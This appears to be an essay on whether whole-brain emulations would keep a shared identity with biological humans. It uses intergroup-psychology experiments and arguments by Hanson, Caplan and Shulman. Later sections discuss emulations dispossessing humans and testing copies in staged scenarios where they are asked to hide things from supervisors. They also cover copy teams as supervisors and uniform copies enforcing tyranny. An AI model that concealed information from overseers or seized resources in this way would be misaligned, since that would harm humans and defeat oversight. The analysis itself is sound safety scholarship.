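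Biological humans could easily judge emulations by a standard based on themselves. If they think that a proper human is born, eats, ages and dies in a living body, then calling emulations human draws attention to what they lack. Nobody thinks of a dolphin as a defective human, because nobody holds dolphins to that standard. An emulation might get more respect as an impressive new kind of being than as a human without a living body.

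Emulations could project too. They might decide that memory and reason are what make someone human, and look down on biological humans, who forget most of their lives and can't be restored from a backup. Dovidio and colleagues cite evidence that majorities project more than minorities, so biological humans would probably project more at first.

Projection is not inevitable, though. Waldzus, Mummendey, Wenzel and a colleague found in 2003 that people who had a more complex picture of the larger category were less inclined to see their own group as typical of it. Humanity is already more varied than the stereotype. Some people live with artificial hearts, breathe through ventilators or take all their food through tubes, and they all count as human. Advocates for emulations could build on this, but opponents would point out that all of these people have living bodies.

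### Harmony without fairness

Another objection is that good relations between groups can hide injustice. In a 2009 experiment by Tamar Saguy, Nicole Tausch, John Dovidio and Felicia Pratto, one group had the power to divide course credits between itself and another. Members of the two groups first talked, either about what they had in common or about how they differed. After talking about what they had in common, they liked each other more and paid less attention to the inequality, and the powerless group expected a fair division. But the powerful group kept more credits for itself, much as it did after talking about differences. The researchers also surveyed Arabs in Israel and found that those with more Jewish friends tended to see Jews as fairer and to support social change less.

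An emulated nurse who heard every day that "we are all human here" might therefore not ask why her emulated colleagues could not vote. Some biological humans might welcome this, since contented emulations would be less likely to organize. But the contentment would depend on emulations not finding out that they were being treated unfairly. The experiment ended with the division of credits, so it can't show how people react once they realize that their friends have treated them unfairly. An emulation who had trusted biological humans might react worse than one who had never expected anything from them.

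Defenders of a common identity can reply that the harm came from letting the powerful group divide the credits as it liked, and that the friendly conversation would have been harmless if a rule had guaranteed equal shares. A dual identity should also make injustice easier to notice, because emulations who still think of themselves as emulations can compare how the two groups are doing. These replies suggest that rights should come before appeals to unity, or at least along with them.

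### Names

The name "uploaded human" would express a dual identity. Hornsey and Hogg's results favor a name like this over plain "human", which might make emulations who valued their differences feel that others were erasing them. But the Colgate experiments suggest that biological humans might pay attention only to the word "uploaded". A first emulation who badly needed help might be more likely to get it if she called herself human, or mentioned only her profession, such as surgeon.

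The name has another weakness. If only emulations carry an adjective, the plain word "human" will still mean someone with a living body, which builds in-group projection into the language. Using "biological human" just as often would treat the two groups alike. Nobody has tested whether paired names would avoid the reaction at Colgate, but researchers could easily do so now by asking people how they would treat an imaginary emulation under each name.

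### Citizenship and shared institutions

Citizenship would give Helena more than a name in common with biological Brazilians. It is the best answer to Saguy's objection because it would come with rights that emulations could enforce. The football study suggests that a strong national identity can reduce distrust between groups within a country. But the effect was larger when the team beat a rival, which is a reason for caution, and a Brazilian identity would do little for biological humans elsewhere. Citizenship also doesn't guarantee acceptance, since Asian Americans who are citizens still get asked where they are really from.

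Shared institutions have the strongest experimental support. The 1989 experiment used mixed seating, a joint name, a single product and a shared reward. A hospital could take a similar approach by putting emulated and biological staff in the same teams and paying them from the same bonus pool. In another experiment that Dovidio and colleagues describe, people conserved a dwindling resource more when they thought of themselves as residents of one city than as students and non-students. Emulations and biological humans who shared a power grid would face a similar problem.

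But Helena's colleagues might treat her as an exception and still think badly of other emulations. The hospital would also have to divide a bonus pool fairly, or it would repeat Saguy's experiment with wages instead of credits.

### Rituals of continuity

A ceremony after uploading could help family and community accept that an emulation is still one of them. Bamford and Danaher quote the Dalai Lama's account of how Tibetan Buddhists recognize a reborn teacher. A child may describe his previous life, pick out his predecessor's possessions and recognize people who were close to the predecessor. The predecessor's disciples then take the child in and train him for the role.

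Helena would pass such tests easily. Her sister could ask about their childhood, and her colleagues could then welcome her back to the ward. Bamford and Danaher also compare two people with severe amnesia. Scott Bolzan's family helped him take up his old identity again, while Benjaman Kyle had nobody to tell him who he was and had to build a new one. An emulation would have the opposite problem, which a ritual would address. She would remember everything, but other people might not agree that she was the same person.

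This support consists of a religious tradition and a few medical cases, so it is much weaker than the evidence for shared institutions. A ritual would establish only that this emulation is Helena, which would not help emulations in general. It would also work badly with copies, because all of Helena's copies would pass the tests equally well. When Tibetans can't decide between several candidates, they may choose one by divination, using balls of dough. A community that could accept only one Helena would likewise have to pick by lot and turn away the rest.

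### Defining humanity by descent or memory

Defining humans without mentioning living bodies might weaken in-group projection. People could define a human as anyone who remembers a human life, or as anyone born to human parents or copied from someone who was.

Memory is the most obvious thing that emulations and biological humans share, and appealing to it might move people more than a rule about ancestry. But a membership test based on memory would exclude newborn babies and people like Bolzan, and it could lead chatbots trained on people's diaries to claim membership.

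Basing the shared identity on descent avoids these problems. It would include babies, people with amnesia and every copy, however many times removed, and it would seem to exclude AIs built from scratch. But some cases are difficult. Emma, the digital brain averaged from thousands of volunteers, would descend from all of them but wouldn't remember being any of them. An emulation would still qualify even if its owner had edited it until it cared about nothing human. Some people would argue that an AI trained on human writing also descends from humanity.

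No experiment has tested either definition, and a definition in a statute might not change what people picture when they hear the word "human". Its main use would be in law, where courts would use it to decide who is human by ancestry, regardless of substrate.

### What happens when copies multiply

If emulations came to outnumber biological humans, the two groups would probably switch positions on a shared identity. Majorities tend to prefer a single common identity and are more likely to treat their own traits as typical of everyone in it. Emulations might insist that everyone was simply human while picturing a human as someone who thinks fast and keeps a backup. Biological humans would then ask for a name of their own and some recognition of bodies, birth and old age. This gives them a selfish reason to accept a dual identity while they are still the majority, since they might need the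 same arrangement later.

Sharing a human identity with emulations would also become more expensive as they multiplied if each copy were given an income. Bostrom and Shulman argue that a society with digital minds could keep a universal safety net only by regulating reproduction, and that it would need to do so in the short run. Without such rules, taxpayers would have a motive to define humanity more narrowly as the number of copies grew. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that closely related copies might hold some rights and responsibilities jointly, which would let a country admit a whole copy family without paying for each member.

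Copying could also help the shared identity last, because each new copy of Helena's original scan could bring back an attachment to biological humans that older emulations had lost. But employers would probably prefer to copy a version with years of experience in the fast economy, and that version might have lost the attachment too.

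## From separate identity to conduct toward biological humans

Emulations who saw themselves as a separate group from biological humans might merely help biological humans less, or they might rob or attack them. The safety argument could hold in the first case but not the second. Social scientists long assumed that loyalty to one's own group and hostility toward other groups go together. If they do, a separate identity would be dangerous in itself.

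### Attachment without hostility

The sociologist William Graham Sumner wrote in 1906 that loyalty within a group and hatred of outsiders "grow together". Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, sides instead with the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued in 1954 that people first become attached to their own group and may then feel anything from mild liking to hatred for outsiders.

Her explanation starts from the fact that humans survive by cooperating. Someone who helped everybody would soon meet people who took the help and gave nothing back. If people limit their help to a group whose members accept the same obligation, they can trust strangers within it at little risk. Neighboring groups can do the same without wishing each other harm. On this account, emulations might trust one another with their saved files and deny biological humans access without disliking them.

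Brewer and Donald Campbell looked for the link Sumner expected between group pride and hostility to outsiders among 30 ethnic groups in East Africa. Almost every group rated itself above all the others on traits such as honesty and friendliness. If pride led to hostility, the proudest groups should have kept the greatest distance from the rest, but the correlation between pride and distance was about zero. With only 30 groups, that estimate is rough enough to be compatible with a true correlation of 0.3.

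Brewer thinks favoritism can do harm. She cites research in which people were less likely to help outsiders in ambiguous situations, gave them less benefit of the doubt when they behaved badly, and saw them as less deserving of public welfare. She suspects that much discrimination develops because people reserve their sympathy and trust for their own group. A government of emulations could treat biological humans badly in this way without bearing them any ill will.

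### A game that separates helping from harming

Someone who takes part in a conflict may want to help her own side or hurt the other, and her conduct usually fits either motive. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation*, designed a game to tell the two apart. Two groups of three play, and each player can keep her tokens or give them to one of two pools. The table gives example payoffs for a token worth 2 points to a player who keeps it.

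| What the player does with the token | She gets | Each teammate gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gives it to the within-group pool | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Gives it to the between-group pool | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A selfish player keeps the token. A player who wants to help her team can use either pool, since the team gains 3 points either way. She has a reason to choose the between-group pool only if she wants the outsiders to lose, or wants her team to be further ahead of them. An older version of the game has no within-group pool, so players can't help their team without hurting the outsiders.

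Weisel and Böhm (2015) summarize the results in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*. In the older version, the contribution rate to the harmful pool was about 30 percent. When Halevy and colleagues added the harmless pool, that rate fell to about 6 percent, and players gave more in total. In a later experiment, groups first played several rounds with only the harmful pool to create a history of conflict, but most players still preferred the harmless pool once it was available.

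This is hard to reconcile with the behavior of the Bristol boys, who gave up money to put their group ahead. But Halevy's groups were artificial too, and their members had no reason to dislike one another. Weisel and Böhm therefore recruited 395 German football fans, mostly through club websites, and told each fan that their two teammates supported the same club as they did. The three opponents were also fans of that club, fans of a club with no special rivalry with it, or fans of a bitter local rival, such as Schalke for Borussia Dortmund fans. Each fan decided what to do with €40, though only six of them, drawn at random, were paid.

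Weisel and Böhm also added a version in which the between-group pool helped the outsiders instead of harming them, at no extra cost to the giver or her team. A fan could then show ill will by choosing the pool that helped only her own side.

| What the game allowed | Helped own side only | Helped own side and harmed the other | Helped both sides | Kept the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping only by harming | – | 58% | – | 42% |
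| Helping with or without harm | 56% | 23% | – | 21% |
| Helping one side or both | 35% | – | 53% | 12% |

Real fans were much more willing to do harm than laboratory groups had been, but they harmed bitter rivals no more often than they harmed others. Rivalry did affect whom they helped. Of the fans facing a bitter rival, 60 percent helped only their own side, although helping both sides would have cost them no more.

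A second study, of 1,550 German students who supported political parties, had similar results. Some opponents were from the far-right NPD, which supporters of the mainstream parties saw as morally opposed to them. Even against these opponents, about half of the students who contributed chose the pool that did no harm. But when they could benefit NPD supporters at no cost to themselves, 85 percent of those who contributed declined.

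If emulations behaved like these players, biological humans would have more reason to fear neglect than attack, but neglect could still kill people. In a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted on Econlib, Hanson writes that biological humans without assets, charity or government transfers would likely starve, because few could earn wages in competition with emulations. Those people would need the kind of help that the fans and students withheld from groups they disliked.

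The game also suggests that emulations' conduct may depend on whether they can help one another without harming biological humans. In the version without a harmless pool, 58 percent of the fans contributed, and many of them presumably just wanted to help their team. If emulations could build data centers using land and power that nobody else wanted, their favoritism would do biological humans little harm. If both groups needed the same electricity, an emulation might vote to take it merely to help other emulations.

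### Rewards and punishments

Psychologists had already noticed a similar pattern in minimal groups. In *Positive–Negative Asymmetry in Social Discrimination* (1998), Amélie Mummendey and Sabine Otten review experiments in which people favored their arbitrary group when dividing up something good, but not something bad. An emulated manager who behaved this way would give emulated staff bigger bonuses but not dock the pay of biological staff, though biological staff would still end up with less money.

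A meta-analysis by Buhl (1999) confirmed that people favor their own group more when handing out good things than bad things, though it found some favoritism with bad things too. The difference was especially large when people divided resources and when members of a minority made the decisions. Early emulations would be a minority, so this is mildly encouraging for biological humans. Buhl also considered that the difference may arise because researchers' measures detect bias less well when people hand out bad things.

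Weisel and Böhm suggest that people may judge doing harm more severely than failing to help. They also note that most of these studies took place in Western societies, which may encourage people to focus more on gains than losses. If restraint about doing harm comes from upbringing, an emulation would keep it from her original's childhood, and emulations of people from non-Western societies might show less of it.

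### What turns favoritism into hostility

Brewer describes several ways attachment to one group can become hostility toward another, of which threat is the best supported. She cites a South African study by Duckitt and Mphuthing in which Black Africans who identified more strongly with their group thought worse of Afrikaners, with whom they saw themselves in conflict. How strongly they identified did not correlate with their attitudes toward English-speaking whites or whites in general. Emulations might likewise resent the particular companies or governments that could delete them, and have nothing against other biological humans. But their resentment could spread, as it did when some of the English ferry passengers blamed the French in general for what a few fishermen had done.

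Feeling worse off than another group also seems to matter. Weisel and Böhm report that in laboratory groups this feeling led players to harm outsiders in the same game where they otherwise did little harm.

Moral disagreement can also lead to hostility. A group that regards its customs as absolute will feel contempt for people who break them. Emulations might come to see deleting a short-lived copy as no worse than forgetting an afternoon, while many biological humans saw it as murder. Brewer thinks that contempt usually leads groups to avoid each other, that they can live apart this way for a long time, and that conflict starts when they face the prospect of close contact. If she is right, putting emulations and biological humans in the same teams would work best before either side came to despise the other.

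She also doubts that common goals always help. Members of one group can rely on one another, but when two groups must cooperate, each has to depend on people it doesn't trust, and a common threat may lead them to look for someone to blame. An attack by AIs built from scratch could therefore divide emulations and biological humans if each suspected the other of helping the machines. Gaertner's students united around a common task, but their groups had no history of conflict.

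Shared values can also cause conflict. According to Brewer, two groups can both feel proud if they value different things, but if they value the same things, only one can rank higher. This is a problem for the safety argument, which relies on emulations having human values. An emulation who wanted respect, influence and a say in how her country was run would compete with biological humans for all three, while an AI that cared only about proving theorems would not. Brewer's case for the routes to hostility other than threat is mostly theoretical, so nobody knows how often they lead to violence.

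### Why emulations might treat humans like retirees

Hanson compares biological humans to retirees. They would begin by owning everything from which the emulation economy grew, so as a group they could live on investments. Workers today could in principle kill all the retirees and take their savings. He argues that they don't, partly because doing so would endanger the legal and financial systems everyone relies on, which is a reason that doesn't depend on affection, and partly because they have personal ties to retirees. Emulations who used the same banks and courts as biological humans, and still had friends among them, would have the same two reasons for restraint.

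He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because workers expect to retire one day but emulations don't expect to become biological. He answers that emulations retire too, and that retired emulations would be vulnerable in much the same way.

Caplan replies on Econlib that Hanson's own assumptions imply that this friendly relationship would end within "an objective year or two", meaning calendar time, in which fast emulations could live through many generations. He reaches a 40 percent chance of dispossession in one calendar year by assuming a 0.5 percent risk per generation. That figure is a guess, but a lower one would only delay the result. At 0.05 percent, the chance would be about 5 percent after one year and 40 percent after ten.

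Hanson's defenders can question whether each generation would decide anew. People today don't reconsider every 25 years whether to rob the old, and an institution that has lasted through many generations may be sturdier than a new one. Caplan notes that Hanson expects the age of emulations to last only a couple of years, so they may disagree less about how long the peace would last than about what a biological person should expect afterward. If emulations are docile, as Caplan expects, he thinks Hanson's prediction is basically right, because humans would own them.

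The weaker point in Hanson's argument is the claim that robbing biological humans would endanger everyone's property. Robbers can leave a legal system working if they choose their victims by a clear rule. In the 1930s, the German state took the businesses and savings of Jewish citizens while other Germans went on using the same banks and courts. A separate emulation identity would supply such a rule. If emulations saw biological humans as people living on savings, a retired emulation would see an attack on them as a danger to herself, but she could feel safe if emulations saw them as the other kind of mind.

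### Choosing and testing the first emulations

Shulman suggests trying to make the first emulations benevolent by choosing them carefully, testing them and guiding their development. Emulations could be tested much more thoroughly than living people. An examiner could copy a saved emulation a thousand times and put each copy in a slightly different staged situation, such as one where other emulations ask the copy to hide something from biological supervisors. No copy would remember the earlier trials, and the examiner could also watch the software itself.

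Examiners could test whether an emulation's identity would change by letting a copy live among other emulations for ten years and seeing whom she came to count as "us". They could then decide whether to use the version saved at the start. At 1,000 times human speed, the test would take less than four days, though the first emulations would probably be too slow for it. It would also create a person with ten years of memories just to learn the result. If other emulations found out what had happened to her, the test could give them a grievance.

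Shulman hopes that emulations with known loyalties could then keep order. He imagines two rival powers checking a treaty with joint teams of copies from both sides. If operators regularly returned the teams to their saved versions, each country could let them in without fearing that what they learned would help an enemy attack it. Biological humans could ask that such teams include copies of people they trust. But Shulman warns that uniform copies could enforce a permanent tyranny as easily as a liberal constitution, so the outcome would depend heavily on who chose the people to copy.

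### Which findings would carry over

Every experiment in this section studied ordinary people, whereas an operator could copy, reset, select or edit emulations. Copying would preserve each person's group psychology but make averages misleading. About 23 of a hundred unrelated football fans would choose to harm the other side when they didn't have to, but among a hundred copies of one fan, almost none or almost all might do so if the choice reflected his character rather than his mood that day. Copying would probably also strengthen favoritism among copies of the same person, since they could predict and so trust one another more easily.

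Resetting an emulation would restore her attachments as they were when she was saved and erase any later friendships and insults, but the insults may matter more. Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues concluded in the meta-analysis *Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact* that bad encounters between members of different groups affect attitudes more than good ones, especially when people can avoid further contact. Resetting might therefore weaken hostility on average, but not if other emulations told her what she had forgotten or if the operator had saved her after she became resentful.

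Selecting which people to emulate would change the mix of dispositions among emulated minds, though every mind would still be human. Generosity and favoritism tended to go together in the 20-country study, so selecting kind people might also select for favoritism. An operator might reduce favoritism by selecting people who are indifferent to groups, but Brewer's account suggests that such people would also be less inclined to trust and help strangers.

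Of the four, only editing could take an emulation outside human psychology altogether. Shulman thinks that operators would try changes resembling the effects of drugs or neurosurgery, that most would do damage, and that competition could force even careful operators to adopt profitable edits that risked altering values. An edit might remove the preference for one's own group, or the reluctance to harm outsiders seen in the games. An operator couldn't learn from studies of people which had happened.

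### Language models as evidence

Language models learned from human writing, and researchers have tested whether they show something like group bias. In *I Am Not Them*, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama 2 a persona that strongly valued individualism in Western languages and collectivism in East Asian ones. The models then rated, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with 17 statements, such as that people should live independently of others. With the persona, their agreement with the persona's values rose somewhat, while their agreement with the opposing values fell three times as much on average.

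Dong and colleagues call this out-group bias. The models' dislike of the other side outweighed their liking for their own, which seems to contradict Brewer, but they were rating ideas, not deciding how to treat people. The persona also told them to care "extremely more" about one set of values, which comes close to telling them to reject the other. These models are several generations old, and the researchers could make ChatGPT's political answers nearly neutral by giving it a persona with the opposite leaning.

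Even a stronger result would be weak evidence about emulations. A model trained on text has learned how people write about "us" and "them", and people may write more often about enemies than about neighbors they ignore. The model could produce a convincing hate letter without wanting any harm to come to the person it described. A faithful emulation would have the brain processes that make people want to see others harmed or recoil from the idea, as well as a reputation to protect and people it would not want to lose.

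### What separate identity does to the safety argument

The argument that emulations would be safe depends on their continuing to see biological humans as part of their own group. If they stopped, biological humans would lose the extra help and trust that people give to insiders, which they might badly need. The plan to use emulated copies of trusted people as supervisors would work less well when the copies had to report on other emulations. This would be less of a problem when they supervised AIs built from scratch, unless they came to see those AIs as part of their group.

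Seeing biological humans as a separate group would not remove an emulated person's love for her daughter, her objections to cruelty or her reluctance to do harm. Nobody can yet be sure of putting these traits into an AI built from scratch, so a faithful emulation who regarded biological humans as foreigners would still be safer than a machine whose goals nobody understood. This advantage is smaller than supporters of emulation usually claim, because people with human values have often treated foreigners terribly.

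People have tended to harm foreigners when the foreigners couldn't fight back. Players in the experimental games faced a group of the same size with the same options, and harming that group gained their own team nothing that a harmless choice wouldn't. Emulations who thought a thousand times faster than biological humans, and did nearly all the work, would be in a very different position, so we can't tell from the games how much of the players' reluctance to do harm would remain.

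The average emulation's attitude might not determine how biological humans are treated either. Nearly a quarter of the football fans harmed the other side for no gain to their own. If a few copy families controlled the power grid or the armed forces, biological humans would depend on the character of the few people they were copied from and on whether anyone could stop the copies. Dividing control among many families and keeping some of it in biological hands would protect biological humans even if emulations did come to see them as a separate group.
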